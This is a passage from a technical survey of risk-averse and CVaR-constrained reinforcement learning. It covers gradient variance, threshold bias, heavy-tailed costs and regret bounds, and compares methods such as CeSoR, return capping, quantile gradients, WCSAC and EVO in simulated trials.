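Tangri and Calliess apply the same calculation to three ways of limiting the probability that cost exceeds β. Each estimate averages a quantity that is zero in some episodes, and its relative variance is roughly one over the expected number of episodes in which that quantity is nonzero. Let p be the probability that an episode's cost exceeds β, and f the probability that an episode has any cost.

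| Constraint | Episodes that count | Relative variance | Number that count if N = 1,000, p = 0.01, ε = 0.02, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | cost above β | order 1/(pN) | 10 |
| CVaR | cost above VaR | order 1/(εN) | 20 |
| Cantelli | any cost | order 1/(fN) | 800 |

The indicator is the noisiest of the three when the policy meets the chance constraint, because p ≤ ε. Early in training, half of the episodes may exceed the limit, and the indicator then uses half of the batch. The Cantelli constraint uses every costly episode to estimate the mean and variance.

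The comparison assumes independent episodes, nonnegative costs and unbiased estimates without a critic. It also needs four further assumptions:

- β and VaR are positive, and there is no lump of probability at VaR.
- Among the episodes that count, the ratio R stays below a fixed constant as p, ε and f change.
- The mean and the mean square, which both enter the Cantelli constraint, do not nearly cancel.
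- The gap between the constrained quantity and its limit stays in proportion to the part estimated from samples.

The last assumption mainly concerns the value of the constraint, which can be much easier to estimate than its gradient. If costs are uniform between 0 and 100, CVaR at ε = 0.02 is 99, and 1,000 episodes estimate it with a standard error of about 0.26. The gradient estimated from the same episodes still has an error of at least 22%.

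The unbiased Cantelli estimates require the true mean cost, which the agent does not know. Tangri and Calliess show that the practical version, which uses the batch mean instead, has a relative variance of at most the same order as the unbiased version, given one more condition on the gradient. They measured the relative variance over 30 training runs in a small grid world with icy tiles. As ε fell, it grew for the indicator and CVaR but stayed flat for Cantelli.

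The advantage disappears when costs are sparse. If f is at most ε, VaR is 0 and every costly episode is in the tail, so CVaR and Cantelli use the same episodes. Policy B, which costs 250 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise, is an example at ε = 0.05. About 40 episodes in 1,000 provide signal under either constraint, and the same is true of a limit on the mean.

A high f is not enough either. Suppose policy B's other episodes each have a cost of 1 instead of 0. Then f is 1, but the accidents still dominate the mean square, and its estimate has the same relative variance as before, about 24/N. The ratio R rises from 1 to 25, and the second assumption is meant to exclude such a large ratio. Cantelli's inequality therefore helps when ordinary costs, such as energy use, are informative about the tail, but not when a rare accident has little to do with them.

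### Bias from the estimated threshold

The derivation used the true VaR, but the agent has to estimate it. Tamar and colleagues prove that this biases the gradient by at most order N^(−1/2) if the cost is bounded and has a smooth, positive density at VaR. Part of their bound is proportional to 1/√(εN) divided by that density, so the bound is weakest for small ε and long tails, where few episodes have costs close to VaR. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) uses the same bound for the gap between the mean and CVaR.

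For their algorithm to converge, the batches must grow without limit, but they can grow slowly. With a step size of 1/i at iteration i, (log i)⁴ episodes per batch are enough, or about 2,300 at iteration 1,000. Chow and colleagues avoid this bias by fixing ν before each batch, but their ν then lags behind the policy.

Leaving out the threshold and applying the ordinary gradient formula to the costs of the worst episodes is far worse. Tamar and colleagues give a counterexample, restated here for costs. Suppose the cost is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and ε = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is 1. The estimate without the threshold averages 1 + 0.8θ, which is 81 at θ = 100 and has the wrong sign for θ below about −1.25.

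The CVaR estimate itself is also biased low, which makes a policy look safer than it is. For any fixed ν, the sampled Rockafellar–Uryasev function is correct on average, but minimizing it fits ν to the batch, so the sampled minimum is on average below the true minimum. For policy B at ε = 0.05, the true CVaR is 200, while the sampled CVaR averages 139 with 20 episodes and about 199 with 1,000.

### Heavy tails and the multiplier

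The constant R depends on the shape of the tail. If we consider only the overruns and ignore the directions z, R is 2 for an exponential cost, 4 for a Pareto cost with tail index 3, and 22 for a Pareto cost with tail index 2.1. R is infinite for a tail index of 2 or less, even though CVaR is finite for any index above 1.

Tamar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming bounded costs, but a bounded cost can still be so large and rare that a batch misses it. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 10,000 with probability 0.001 and zero otherwise has a CVaR of 200 at ε = 0.05. A batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no high-cost episode, in which case the estimated CVaR and its gradient are both zero.

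This noise also affects the Lagrange multiplier λ. With a limit of 150 and a step size of 0.01, λ should rise by 0.5 per update under this policy. But it falls by 1.5 after a batch with no accident (unless it reaches zero first), rises by 0.5 after one accident and rises by 2.5 after two. The policy update then multiplies the CVaR gradient by λ, so an increase in λ from 1 to 5 multiplies the variance from the tail by 25. The noise therefore has the most influence when the update puts the most weight on bringing CVaR back within the limit.

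### When the gradient vanishes

If every tail episode has the same cost, that cost is the VaR, so no episode's cost exceeds the VaR and the estimated gradient is zero. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* notes that papers often overlook this case because they assume continuous rewards.

More data may not help, because the true gradient can itself be zero. Suppose a robot falls in 30% of episodes, each fall costs 100, and CVaR averages the worst 5% of episodes (ε = 0.05). CVaR is then 100 and stays there until falls become rarer than 5%, so its gradient is zero, and raising λ has no effect. A limit on the mean cost would still push the robot to fall less often.

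Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little smooth noise to discrete rewards so that their theory applies, and they saw no problem with the discrete scores in Tetris. But noise unrelated to the policy would not help this robot learn which actions prevent falls.

### How many episodes any learner needs

Regret bounds show how much of the difficulty comes from the problem itself and how much from the gradient method. Regret is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy in use, summed over K episodes. The bounds below apply to unconstrained CVaR optimisation in problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, with total reward scaled to between 0 and 1.

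Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first such bound for CVaR. Their agent plans with an optimistic model, in which poorly explored actions may lead to a state with maximum reward. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, improved the bound and proved a lower limit that no algorithm can beat on every problem. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, showed without assuming continuous returns that the 2023 algorithm reaches this limit for large K.

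| Result | Regret, ignoring constants and logarithms | Returns covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, upper bound | √(S³AHK)/ε | any |
| Wang and colleagues, upper bound | √(SAK)/ε | any |
| Wang and colleagues, upper bound | √(SAK/ε) | continuous, density bounded away from zero |
| Chen, upper bound | √(SAK/ε) for large K | any |
| Wang and colleagues, lower bound | √(SAK/ε) | hardest cases |

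The older bounds grow as 1/ε and the newer ones as 1/√ε, so the number of episodes needed to bring the average gap per episode down to a given size is proportional to 1/ε² under the older bounds and 1/ε under the newer ones. At ε = 0.02, these factors are 2,500 and 50. But Chen's bound also has lower-order terms that still grow as 1/ε. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.02, the main term dominates only after roughly 640 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

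The lower bound comes from comparing two actions, one that fails with probability ε and one that fails with probability ε − δ, where a failure incurs a loss of 1. Their CVaRs are 1 and 1 − δ/ε, so they differ by Δ = δ/ε. Telling the two failure rates apart takes on the order of ε/δ² episodes, which equals 1/(εΔ²). By comparison, 1/Δ² episodes can be enough to detect a difference of Δ between two means.

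Nested CVaR is more demanding. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) gives an algorithm whose number of simulated transitions grows as 1/ε². *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) concludes that this dependence on ε is correct.

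*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds both regret and constraint violation, but it constrains expected cost rather than CVaR. The comparison of two failure rates still applies to a CVaR limit. If the limit lies halfway between the CVaRs for those two rates, just checking whether a given policy complies takes on the order of 1/(εΔ²) episodes.

The factor 1/ε is therefore unavoidable for an agent that learns only from ordinary episodes and has no prior knowledge of how the tail relates to the rest of the distribution. The extra factor in the older regret bounds, the bias from a poor threshold, and much of the noise in λ are avoidable. In the problems used to prove the lower bound, the outcome appears only at the last step, so earlier steps give no sign of a failure. An agent may need fewer episodes if near misses show which actions are dangerous, or if a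 simulator can generate rare bad outcomes on demand.

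## Simulated trials of methods that use tail samples better

Researchers have tried to learn more from each batch of episodes by sampling dangerous conditions more often, restricting the policy, spreading the tail objective over individual steps, or adding a second gradient that uses every episode. Most of these methods maximise the CVaR of the return, the total reward of an episode, without a separate cost or limit, so the tail is the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns.

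### An early attempt: optimistic exploration

In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) noted that earlier CVaR methods left exploration to chance. Their agent learns a distribution of future returns for each action in each state, and artificially improves that distribution for actions it has rarely tried. After n tries, it moves a probability of c/√n from the lowest outcomes to the best possible one. With c = 1, this shifts 10% of the probability after 100 tries and 1% after 10,000.

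They tested the agent at ε = 0.25 on a machine-replacement problem and on simulators of HIV and diabetes treatment, with ten runs per method. It learned faster than agents that explored through random actions. For diabetes, they tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested on three others. The share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% to 4.2% for the first test patient, 2.3% to 1.4% for the second and 3.3% to 1.7% for the third.

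The agent always picks the action with the highest CVaR of future return. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that Lim and Malik later gave counterexamples in which this rule finds neither the best static nor the best nested CVaR. Later work has mostly returned to policy gradients.

### Sampling harder conditions

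*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* shows how the ordinary CVaR gradient fails in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands an exponentially distributed payment with a mean of 32. The average payment per crossing is only 6.4, so the short route has the higher mean return. But the payment averages 76 in the worst 5% of crossings, so an agent with ε = 0.05 should take the longer route.

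The agent trained with the ordinary gradient never learned to do so. At one stage, 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, and each of these returned −32. In most updates the worst 5% of the batch were all such episodes, so the gradient was zero. The agent took the long route in up to half of a batch, but it learned nothing from those episodes because of blindness to success.

A larger batch does not help. Suppose a fraction b of episodes share the lowest return, and b is larger than ε. The gradient then stays at zero unless, by chance, less than a fraction ε of the batch has that return. With N episodes per batch, the probability that this happens at least once in n updates is at most

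$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

For b = 0.25, ε = 0.05 and N = 400, this is below one in ten million even over a million updates.

The paper's method, CeSoR, combines two remedies. The first is a schedule that starts the tail fraction at 1, where CVaR equals the mean, and lowers it steadily to ε over the first 80% of training. The second is a sampler based on the cross-entropy method, a general technique for simulating rare events. The sampler requires control over some conditions of the episode, here the guard's probability and average payment. After each batch, it refits these settings to the worst episodes so that later batches contain more like them.

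To keep the gradient correct, CeSoR weights each episode by its original probability divided by its new one. If the sampler raises the probability of a guard from 0.2 to 0.8, episodes with a guard get a weight of 0.25 and those without get a weight of 4. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, in case other conditions become dangerous as the agent learns.

In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when it used both the sampler and the schedule. With the sampler alone, it still overlooked the long route. With the schedule alone, it noticed the long route but preferred the short one, because the schedule weakens risk aversion early in training.

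The second test, at ε = 0.01, was a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The lead car makes 20 random choices, each with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes contain one. CeSoR had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had. The ordinary CVaR gradient did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, CeSoR kept five servers running and added more at peak load, while the ordinary CVaR agent ran eight at all times. The main text does not give the number of training runs for these results, so it is hard to say how much they vary.

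Designers have enough control over conditions to use the sampler in most simulators, and sometimes outside them. For example, a company can choose the hours at which its test cars collect data. But the sampler helps only with risks that come from the conditions it controls.

CeSoR clips all weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which introduces a bias. Suppose the sampler raises the chance of an emergency brake from 0.2% to 5% per choice and scales down the other actions in proportion. An episode with one brake should have a weight of about 0.10, but clipping doubles it to 0.20. CeSoR computes the threshold only from the 80 episodes in each batch that use the original conditions, so at ε = 0.01 the threshold is the worst return of the 80.

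### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo and colleagues start from the observation that many tasks call for caution in only a few states. A driver on an empty motorway can behave as if risk did not matter. They therefore write the policy as

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s),$$

where πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one and w(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The CVaR gradient trains w and π′. A separate algorithm trains πⁿ on all stored episodes, including those outside the tail. The agent makes a new draw at every step, unlike the mixtures discussed earlier, which choose one policy for a whole episode.

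Each task was run with ten seeds. The first was a small maze at ε = 0.1, where one cell on the short route adds random noise with a standard deviation of 30. The noise averages zero overall, but in the worst tenth of cases it averages a loss of about 53 points, far more than the loss from the few extra steps of the long route. The ordinary gradient failed, while the mixture learned the long route. In this task, though, πⁿ was the exact risk-neutral optimum from the start.

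In a lunar landing task, also at ε = 0.1, landing on the right half of the ground added noise with a standard deviation of 100. The mixture ended with about the same return as a risk-neutral agent but landed on the left more often. At ε = 0.2, the mixture steered two simulated walking robots away from a noisy region, while the ordinary gradient left them near the starting point. Both succeeded on a third robot task, balancing a pendulum. Two methods that learn return distributions generally did poorly.

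Luo and colleagues mostly measured caution by behaviour, such as the share of landings on the left, so it is unclear how much CVaR improved. They also chose tasks that suit the method and did not establish how it performs when caution is needed almost everywhere.

### Capping the return

For a return R, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives CVaR as the maximum over ν of ν − E[max(ν − R, 0)]/ε. The shortfall max(ν − R, 0) equals ν − min(R, ν), so with ν fixed, maximising the first expression is the same as maximising the average of min(R, ν), the return capped at ν.

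Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Return Capping* that this gives a CVaR-optimal policy if the cap is the VaR of the best policy. This follows from the formula. At any ν, the expression is at most the policy's CVaR, and for the best policy the two are equal when ν is that policy's VaR. A policy that maximises the expression at this ν therefore has a CVaR at least as high as the best policy's.

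The cap can be spread over the episode. If $R_t$ is the total reward up to step t, the agent receives the adjusted reward

$$\tilde r_t=\min(R_t,\nu)-\min(R_{t-1},\nu).$$

One of the test tasks is a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each of which wins with probability 0.8. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean, 268 tokens, but loses all of them in 74% of games. Suppose an agent bets more carefully, ends 14 tokens ahead, and the cap is 8:

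| Bet | Reward | Total so far | Capped total | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | −5 | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | −2 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 0 |

The third bet loses 5 tokens but counts as −3, because 2 of those tokens were above the cap. The fifth bet's loss does not count. The adjusted rewards add up to 8, the capped return. With a threshold of 8, the ordinary CVaR gradient would give this episode a weight of zero. Under capping, the episode counts as good, and the agent can also learn which bets helped.

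Capping the return adds no information by itself, because the capped return differs from the negative shortfall only by the constant ν, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. The benefit comes from crediting individual steps, subtracting a learned value estimate and, most of all, setting the cap higher than the current policy's VaR. In the guarded maze, where that VaR was −32, a higher cap makes episodes that reach the target score better than those that do not, so the gradient is no longer zero.

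The best policy's VaR is usually unknown, so Mead and colleagues move the cap part of the way towards the latest batch's VaR after each update, but never below a preset minimum. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, since the best policy's VaR cannot be lower. In the betting game, never betting gives a CVaR gain of 0, and they set the minimum slightly above such a baseline. The moving cap can still settle at the VaR of a mediocre policy, because the search over ν can have local optima when the policy adapts to ν.

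The trials compared capping with three baselines: the ordinary CVaR gradient, a stronger version of that gradient built on the standard algorithm PPO, and PPO trained to maximize the mean return. The tasks were the betting game at ε = 0.2, a route-planning problem with random travel costs, and variants of the guarded maze. Capping reportedly performed consistently better than the baselines.

### Predicting whether an episode will end in the tail

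Another way to spread the objective is to weight each reward by the probability, given the episode so far, that the return will end up in the tail:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf 1\{R\le\nu\}\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,\mathbb{P}\big(R\le\nu\mid\text{episode up to and including }r_t\big)\Big].$$

Each reward can be weighted by the episode's chance of ending in the tail, so a reward of 10 received when that chance is 30% counts as 3. Kim and Min used this weighting in a policy-gradient method in 2024 and trained a network to predict the probabilities.

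Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, turned it into a method that learns the value of each action. Let y be ν minus the reward so far. The agent learns g, the probability that the remaining reward will be at most y, and f, the average remaining reward with all episodes above y counted as zero. Both can be learned step by step:

$$g_t=\mathbb{E}[g_{t+1}],\qquad f_t=\mathbb{E}[f_{t+1}+g_{t+1}\,r_t].$$

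The agent picks the action with the highest f − yg, which is the one with the smallest expected shortfall. To counter blindness to success, it also randomizes its starting ν during training, so that it behaves boldly in some episodes and cautiously in others.

They tested the method at ε = 0.1 on two problems small enough for a table of values:

| CVaR of return | Risk-neutral agent | Predictive Q-learning | Optimum |
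|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method closed about 90% of the gap to the optimum in the tree and half of it in the grid. A version that received the shortfall only at the end of the episode was less stable in both and settled on a worse policy in the tree. The learning curves for the tree are averages over ten runs.

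In a further experiment, randomly varying ν did not remove the blindness. Agents that started from scratch got stuck on poor routes whether or not ν varied. Only agents that started from a risk-neutral solution found the safer routes, and varying ν helped them do so faster.

The theory assumes that no single value of the remaining return has positive probability, which rules out costs such as a count of collisions. The method still came close to the optimum on the decision tree, which violates this assumption because its safe action gives a fixed reward.

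### Adding quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* uses this to write the same objective in two ways at once:

$$\max_\pi\ (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}(R)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U[0,\varepsilon]}\big[q_u(R)\big].$$

Here $q_u$ is the return that a fraction u of episodes fall below, and u is drawn evenly from the tail. The two terms are equal, so ω changes only how the agent estimates the gradient, not which policy is best.

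The second term helps because quantiles, unlike CVaR, allow dynamic programming. If Q(s, u, a) is the best achievable quantile at level u after action a in state s, then

$$Q(s,u,a)=q_u\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',U,a')\Big),$$

where U is a random level between 0 and 1. Every step of every episode can update such a function. The practical algorithm learns a quantile function for its current policy, uses it to judge each action, and combines the resulting gradient with the ordinary CVaR gradient. It is not known whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. In two of the three test tasks, ω fell from 0.5 to 0 during training, which left only the ordinary gradient at the end.

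The trials used ten seeds and 20 episodes per update. The tail level ε was 0.1 on the noisy maze and 0.2 on the landing and pendulum tasks, so each update had two tail episodes on the maze and four on the other tasks.

| Method | Maze | Landing | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CVaR gradient | failed | slow | slow, but cautious |
| Policy mixing | not tested | slightly better than ordinary | faster than ordinary |
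| Predictive weights (2024) | failed after early progress | failed | high return, not reliably cautious |
| Return capping | high return, long route in only some runs | high return | high return, not reliably cautious |
| Quantile gradients | long route, learned quickly | highest CVaR, nearly all landings on the left | high return and cautious |

This is the most direct comparison of the remedies, but it may understate how well the methods other than mixing perform. Those methods could learn only from fresh episodes, whereas Mead and colleagues built capping on PPO, which reuses each batch. The paper also leaves out the two walking robots from the mixing study, because those agents can earn a high return while wandering near the start, which makes caution hard to recognise.

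The implementation tracks only ten quantile levels, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. At ε = 0.1, only the first is in the tail, so the quantile term reduces to a single VaR. This works for the maze, where the noise is normally distributed and shows up on most visits. An accident with a probability of 1% might not change the 0.05 quantile at all, and the agent would need a much finer grid.

### Which remedies carry over to a constraint

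A constrained agent is less prone to blindness to success because it has a separate reward term that uses every episode. Suppose the guarded maze had a reward for reaching the target and a CVaR limit on payments to the guard. Episodes in which the agent went nowhere would include no payments, and the agent would learn to reach the target from the reward gradient. The tail would contain the payments to the guard, which the limit is meant to control.

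The gradient of the constraint can still vanish, as it did at ε = 0.05 for the robot that fell in 30% of episodes at a cost of 100 each. The idea behind the minimum cap solves this problem, with the constraint's limit β as the cap on ν. Since F(ν) is never below ν, no threshold above β can satisfy F(ν) ≤ β, so the designer can keep ν at or below β from the start. With β = 50, each fall then has an overrun of at least 50, and the policy update makes falls rarer. Once they occur in less than 5% of episodes, ν drifts down to 0, and the robot meets the limit when the rate reaches 2.5%. The algorithm of Chow and colleagues already keeps ν within a preset range, so the designer only needs to set the upper end of that range to β.

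The step-by-step version of capping also carries over, with the penalty at each step equal to the increase in the overrun. If costs are never negative, this penalty is zero until the accumulated cost passes ν, and the step's full cost after that. Predictive weights can spread the same overrun for a fixed ν, and quantile gradients can replace part of the CVaR gradient in the Lagrangian. Policy mixing only restricts the form of the policy, so it works with any objective, but it helps less when the reward term already provides a learning signal from every episode.

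These four changes improve the policy update but do not reduce the noise in the CVaR estimate, which the multiplier λ depends on. Cross-entropy sampling improves both the update and the estimate, because the weighted episodes can also be used to estimate F(ν). Clipping the weights would tend to overstate the tail cost, making the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

These are inferences from how the methods work, since the trials maximised CVaR rather than constraining it. The only constrained agent was a baseline, the actor-critic of Chow and Ghavamzadeh. Keramati and colleagues implemented it but could not get it to perform well even on machine replacement, their simplest task. They point to its many settings, including three learning-rate schedules and the starting value of λ.

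The tail fractions are also larger than many safety limits would need. The trials of mixing, predictive Q-learning and quantile gradients used tails of 10% or 20%. Only CeSoR used tails of 5% and 1%, and it had 400 episodes per update and control over the environment. With a 1% tail, a batch of 20 episodes would contain a tail episode only about once in every five or six updates.

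## Simulated trials of CVaR-constrained deep reinforcement learning

Several algorithms train a neural policy to maximise mean reward under a limit on tail risk. A batch contains few tail episodes, so most of these algorithms learn or assume a shape for the cost distribution, which lets them use ordinary episodes as well to estimate the tail. The policy's safety then depends on how well that shape matches the true distribution.

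### A floor under the worst returns

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces CPPO, an algorithm that keeps the average of the worst returns above a floor and uses no separate cost. CPPO updates the policy, the threshold ν and the multiplier λ much as Chow and colleagues' algorithm does.

They aim to make the agent robust to a changed environment or faulty sensors. They prove an upper bound on the mean return lost to either disturbance, and this bound grows with the gap in value between the best and worst states. Raising the worst values narrows the gap, but nobody can measure the value of every state, so they constrain the tail of sampled returns instead. This is a loose substitute because the sampled returns all begin in the usual starting states and the constraint does not limit the value of the best state.

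CPPO also resets its floor after each batch, based on that batch's returns, so the floor can guide training but is not a fixed safety requirement. On simulated robots, CPPO earned competitive rewards and was more robust to disturbances than standard methods and earlier CVaR algorithms.

### A Gaussian model of future cost

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, which became the usual baseline for later work. It trains one neural network to predict the mean m(s, a) of the future cost after an action, and another to predict the variance v(s, a). If future cost is Gaussian, these two numbers determine its CVaR:

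$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C\mid s,a)\approx m(s,a)+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon))}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{v(s,a)}.$$

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The factor in front of the square root is 0.80 at ε = 0.5 and 2.06 at ε = 0.05. The algorithm can train both networks on every stored step, including steps from old policies, so it does not have to wait for tail episodes.

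WCSAC raises λ when the estimated CVaR, averaged over stored states, exceeds the limit. That average can be lower than the CVaR of the whole episode even if every estimate is correct. In the earlier coin-toss example, the average is 50 and the episode's CVaR is 62.5. The estimate also covers only future cost, so an agent that has already used most of its budget faces the same limit as one that has used none.

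Yang and colleagues reported that WCSAC controlled risk better than methods that limit the mean. A year later, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, warned that the Gaussian model may underestimate cost. They added a version that learns the quantiles of future cost directly. Both versions behaved safely when costs were Gaussian, and the quantile version did better when they were not. Kim and Oh (2022) also make the Gaussian assumption in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*.

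The size and direction of the error depend on the tail fraction. Policy B, which costs 250 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise, has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 49:

| Tail fraction ε | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate | Highest CVaR possible with this mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 49 | 59 |
| 25% | 40 | 72 | 95 |
| 5% | 200 | 111 | 224 |
| 1% | 250 | 141 | 497 |

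The Gaussian model overestimates this policy's CVaR at tail fractions of 25% and 50%, but underestimates it by almost half at 5%. A trial that uses a large tail fraction can therefore make the Gaussian assumption look safe when it would fail at a small one.

Tangri and Calliess trained policies to exceed a cost limit in at most 2% of episodes, then measured the error from assuming a Gaussian tail. On EcoAnt, a simulated walking robot with a battery budget, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. A Gaussian tail would put the probability of exceeding it at around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher. On PointGoal, a navigation task with hazards, the limit was 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian estimate was too low by a factor of about 30,000.

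These factors apply to the probability of a violation, and the error in CVaR is much smaller. At ε = 0.02, the Gaussian formula puts CVaR 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the most it can be under any distribution is 7. With the correct mean and variance, the formula understates the distance from the mean to CVaR by a factor of at most 2.9, so the true CVaR can still exceed its limit by a lot. Tangri and Calliess did not run WCSAC itself, because it learns from stored data and their other methods do not.

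### Enforcing the limit inside each update

A Lagrange multiplier reacts only after the agent has broken the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm for mean-cost limits, tries to satisfy the limit at every update:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates how reward and cost would change under slightly different policies.
2. It considers only policies within a small distance of the current one, called the trust region, because the estimates become unreliable further away.
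3. Among these, it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets the limit. If none does, it takes the step that reduces cost most.

*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to CVaR. The algorithm, CVaR-CPO, adds information about past cost to the state and relies on a bound on how far CVaR can differ between two policies. It learns the distribution of costs and computes CVaR from the learned quantiles, so it does not need the Gaussian assumption. In experiments on control tasks, the agents met their safety constraints and performed about as well as most other safe reinforcement learning methods.

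Tangri and Calliess built their Cantelli method, Canary, on the same machinery. The Cantelli condition depends on the variance of the cost, so the agent must predict the square of an episode's total cost. A square is not a sum of separate step costs, but it becomes one if the agent knows the cost $y_t$ accumulated before each step. Without discounting,

$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2\,y_t\,c_t\big).$$

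If two steps cost 3 and 4, the first contributes 9 and the second contributes 16 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 40, which gives 49, or 7². If no policy in the trust region has an acceptable mean cost, Canary then chooses an update that lowers the mean. If the mean can be made acceptable but the Cantelli condition cannot be met, it moves the policy closer to meeting that condition. It maximises reward only when both requirements can be met.

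### Fitting a curve to the extreme tail

Extreme value theory offers another way to stretch a small sample. For many distributions, the amount by which a cost exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>u+x\mid C>u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\eta x}{\tau}\Big)^{-1/\eta}.$$

The scale τ measures the typical size of the excess, and the shape η measures how heavy the tail is. The fitted curve estimates costs rarer than any in the sample.

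Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this curve in a constrained algorithm called EVO. They set u to the mean cost, fit the curve to the episodes above it, and use the fitted curve to estimate a high quantile of the excess. The mean plus this quantile must stay below the limit. The constraint is therefore closer to a VaR limit than a CVaR limit and does not restrict costs beyond the quantile. EVO also replays experiences with extreme rewards or costs more often during training.

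Gao and colleagues trained agents on navigation tasks and simulated robots with a cost limit of 25 and six random seeds per method. EVO soon brought the cost below the limit and kept it there, with rewards similar to those of CPO. CPO exceeded the limit on one of the navigation tasks, and WCSAC exceeded it on two other tasks. When they replaced EVO's fitted quantile with a constant, the agent still met the limit but earned less reward.

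The fit itself rests on weak ground. The theory requires a high threshold, whereas EVO uses the mean. The samples are also small. Gao and colleagues used 20 samples in their main comparison and reported good results on one task with only 10. For 20 excesses, the usual large-sample formula gives η a standard error of about 0.27 when η is 0.2. Suppose half of all episodes cost more than u = 5, and τ = 4. The fitted curve then gives these values:

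| Shape η | VaR at α = 0.95 | VaR at α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.7 | 54 |
| 0.4 | 20.1 | 115 |

Twenty excesses cannot reliably tell these two shapes apart. The uncertainty matters little at the 95% level but doubles the estimate at 99.9%.

EVO enlarges the sample by reusing costs from older policies, multiplying each cost by the ratio of the new action probability to the old one. This correction works for a mean but is wrong for a tail, because it turns a cost of 100 into 200 when the action has become twice as likely, even though no episode had a cost of 200. The correct procedure leaves the cost at 100 and gives it twice the weight.

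Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit the same type of curve to estimate CVaR, which they minimise rather than constrain. Once the threshold is chosen, software can differentiate the estimate automatically, so a neural network can be trained on it directly. They tested the method on hedging, where an agent trades to offset possible financial losses, in a market with rare extreme movements. Their agents hedged much like agents trained on the plain tail average under normal conditions, but lost less in extreme scenarios at every training sample size in the study.

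### Exploring under a tail limit

A tail limit can also stop an agent from finding a good policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a constrained version of the guarded maze. The short route costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long route always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, which satisfies a mean limit of 5, but its CVaR at α = 0.95 is 20, so the agent should take the long route. WCSAC often took neither route, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one and stopped exploring it.

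Their algorithm, ORAC, trains the policy as WCSAC does but collects data with a more adventurous one. It trains several networks to predict reward and cost, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Where the networks disagree, the exploring policy assumes a higher reward and a lower CVaR than their average predictions. It shifts each action in the direction that improves

$$\hat R(s,a)-\bar\lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}(s,a),\qquad \bar\lambda=\max\big(0,\ \lambda-\beta+\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}(s,a)\big).$$

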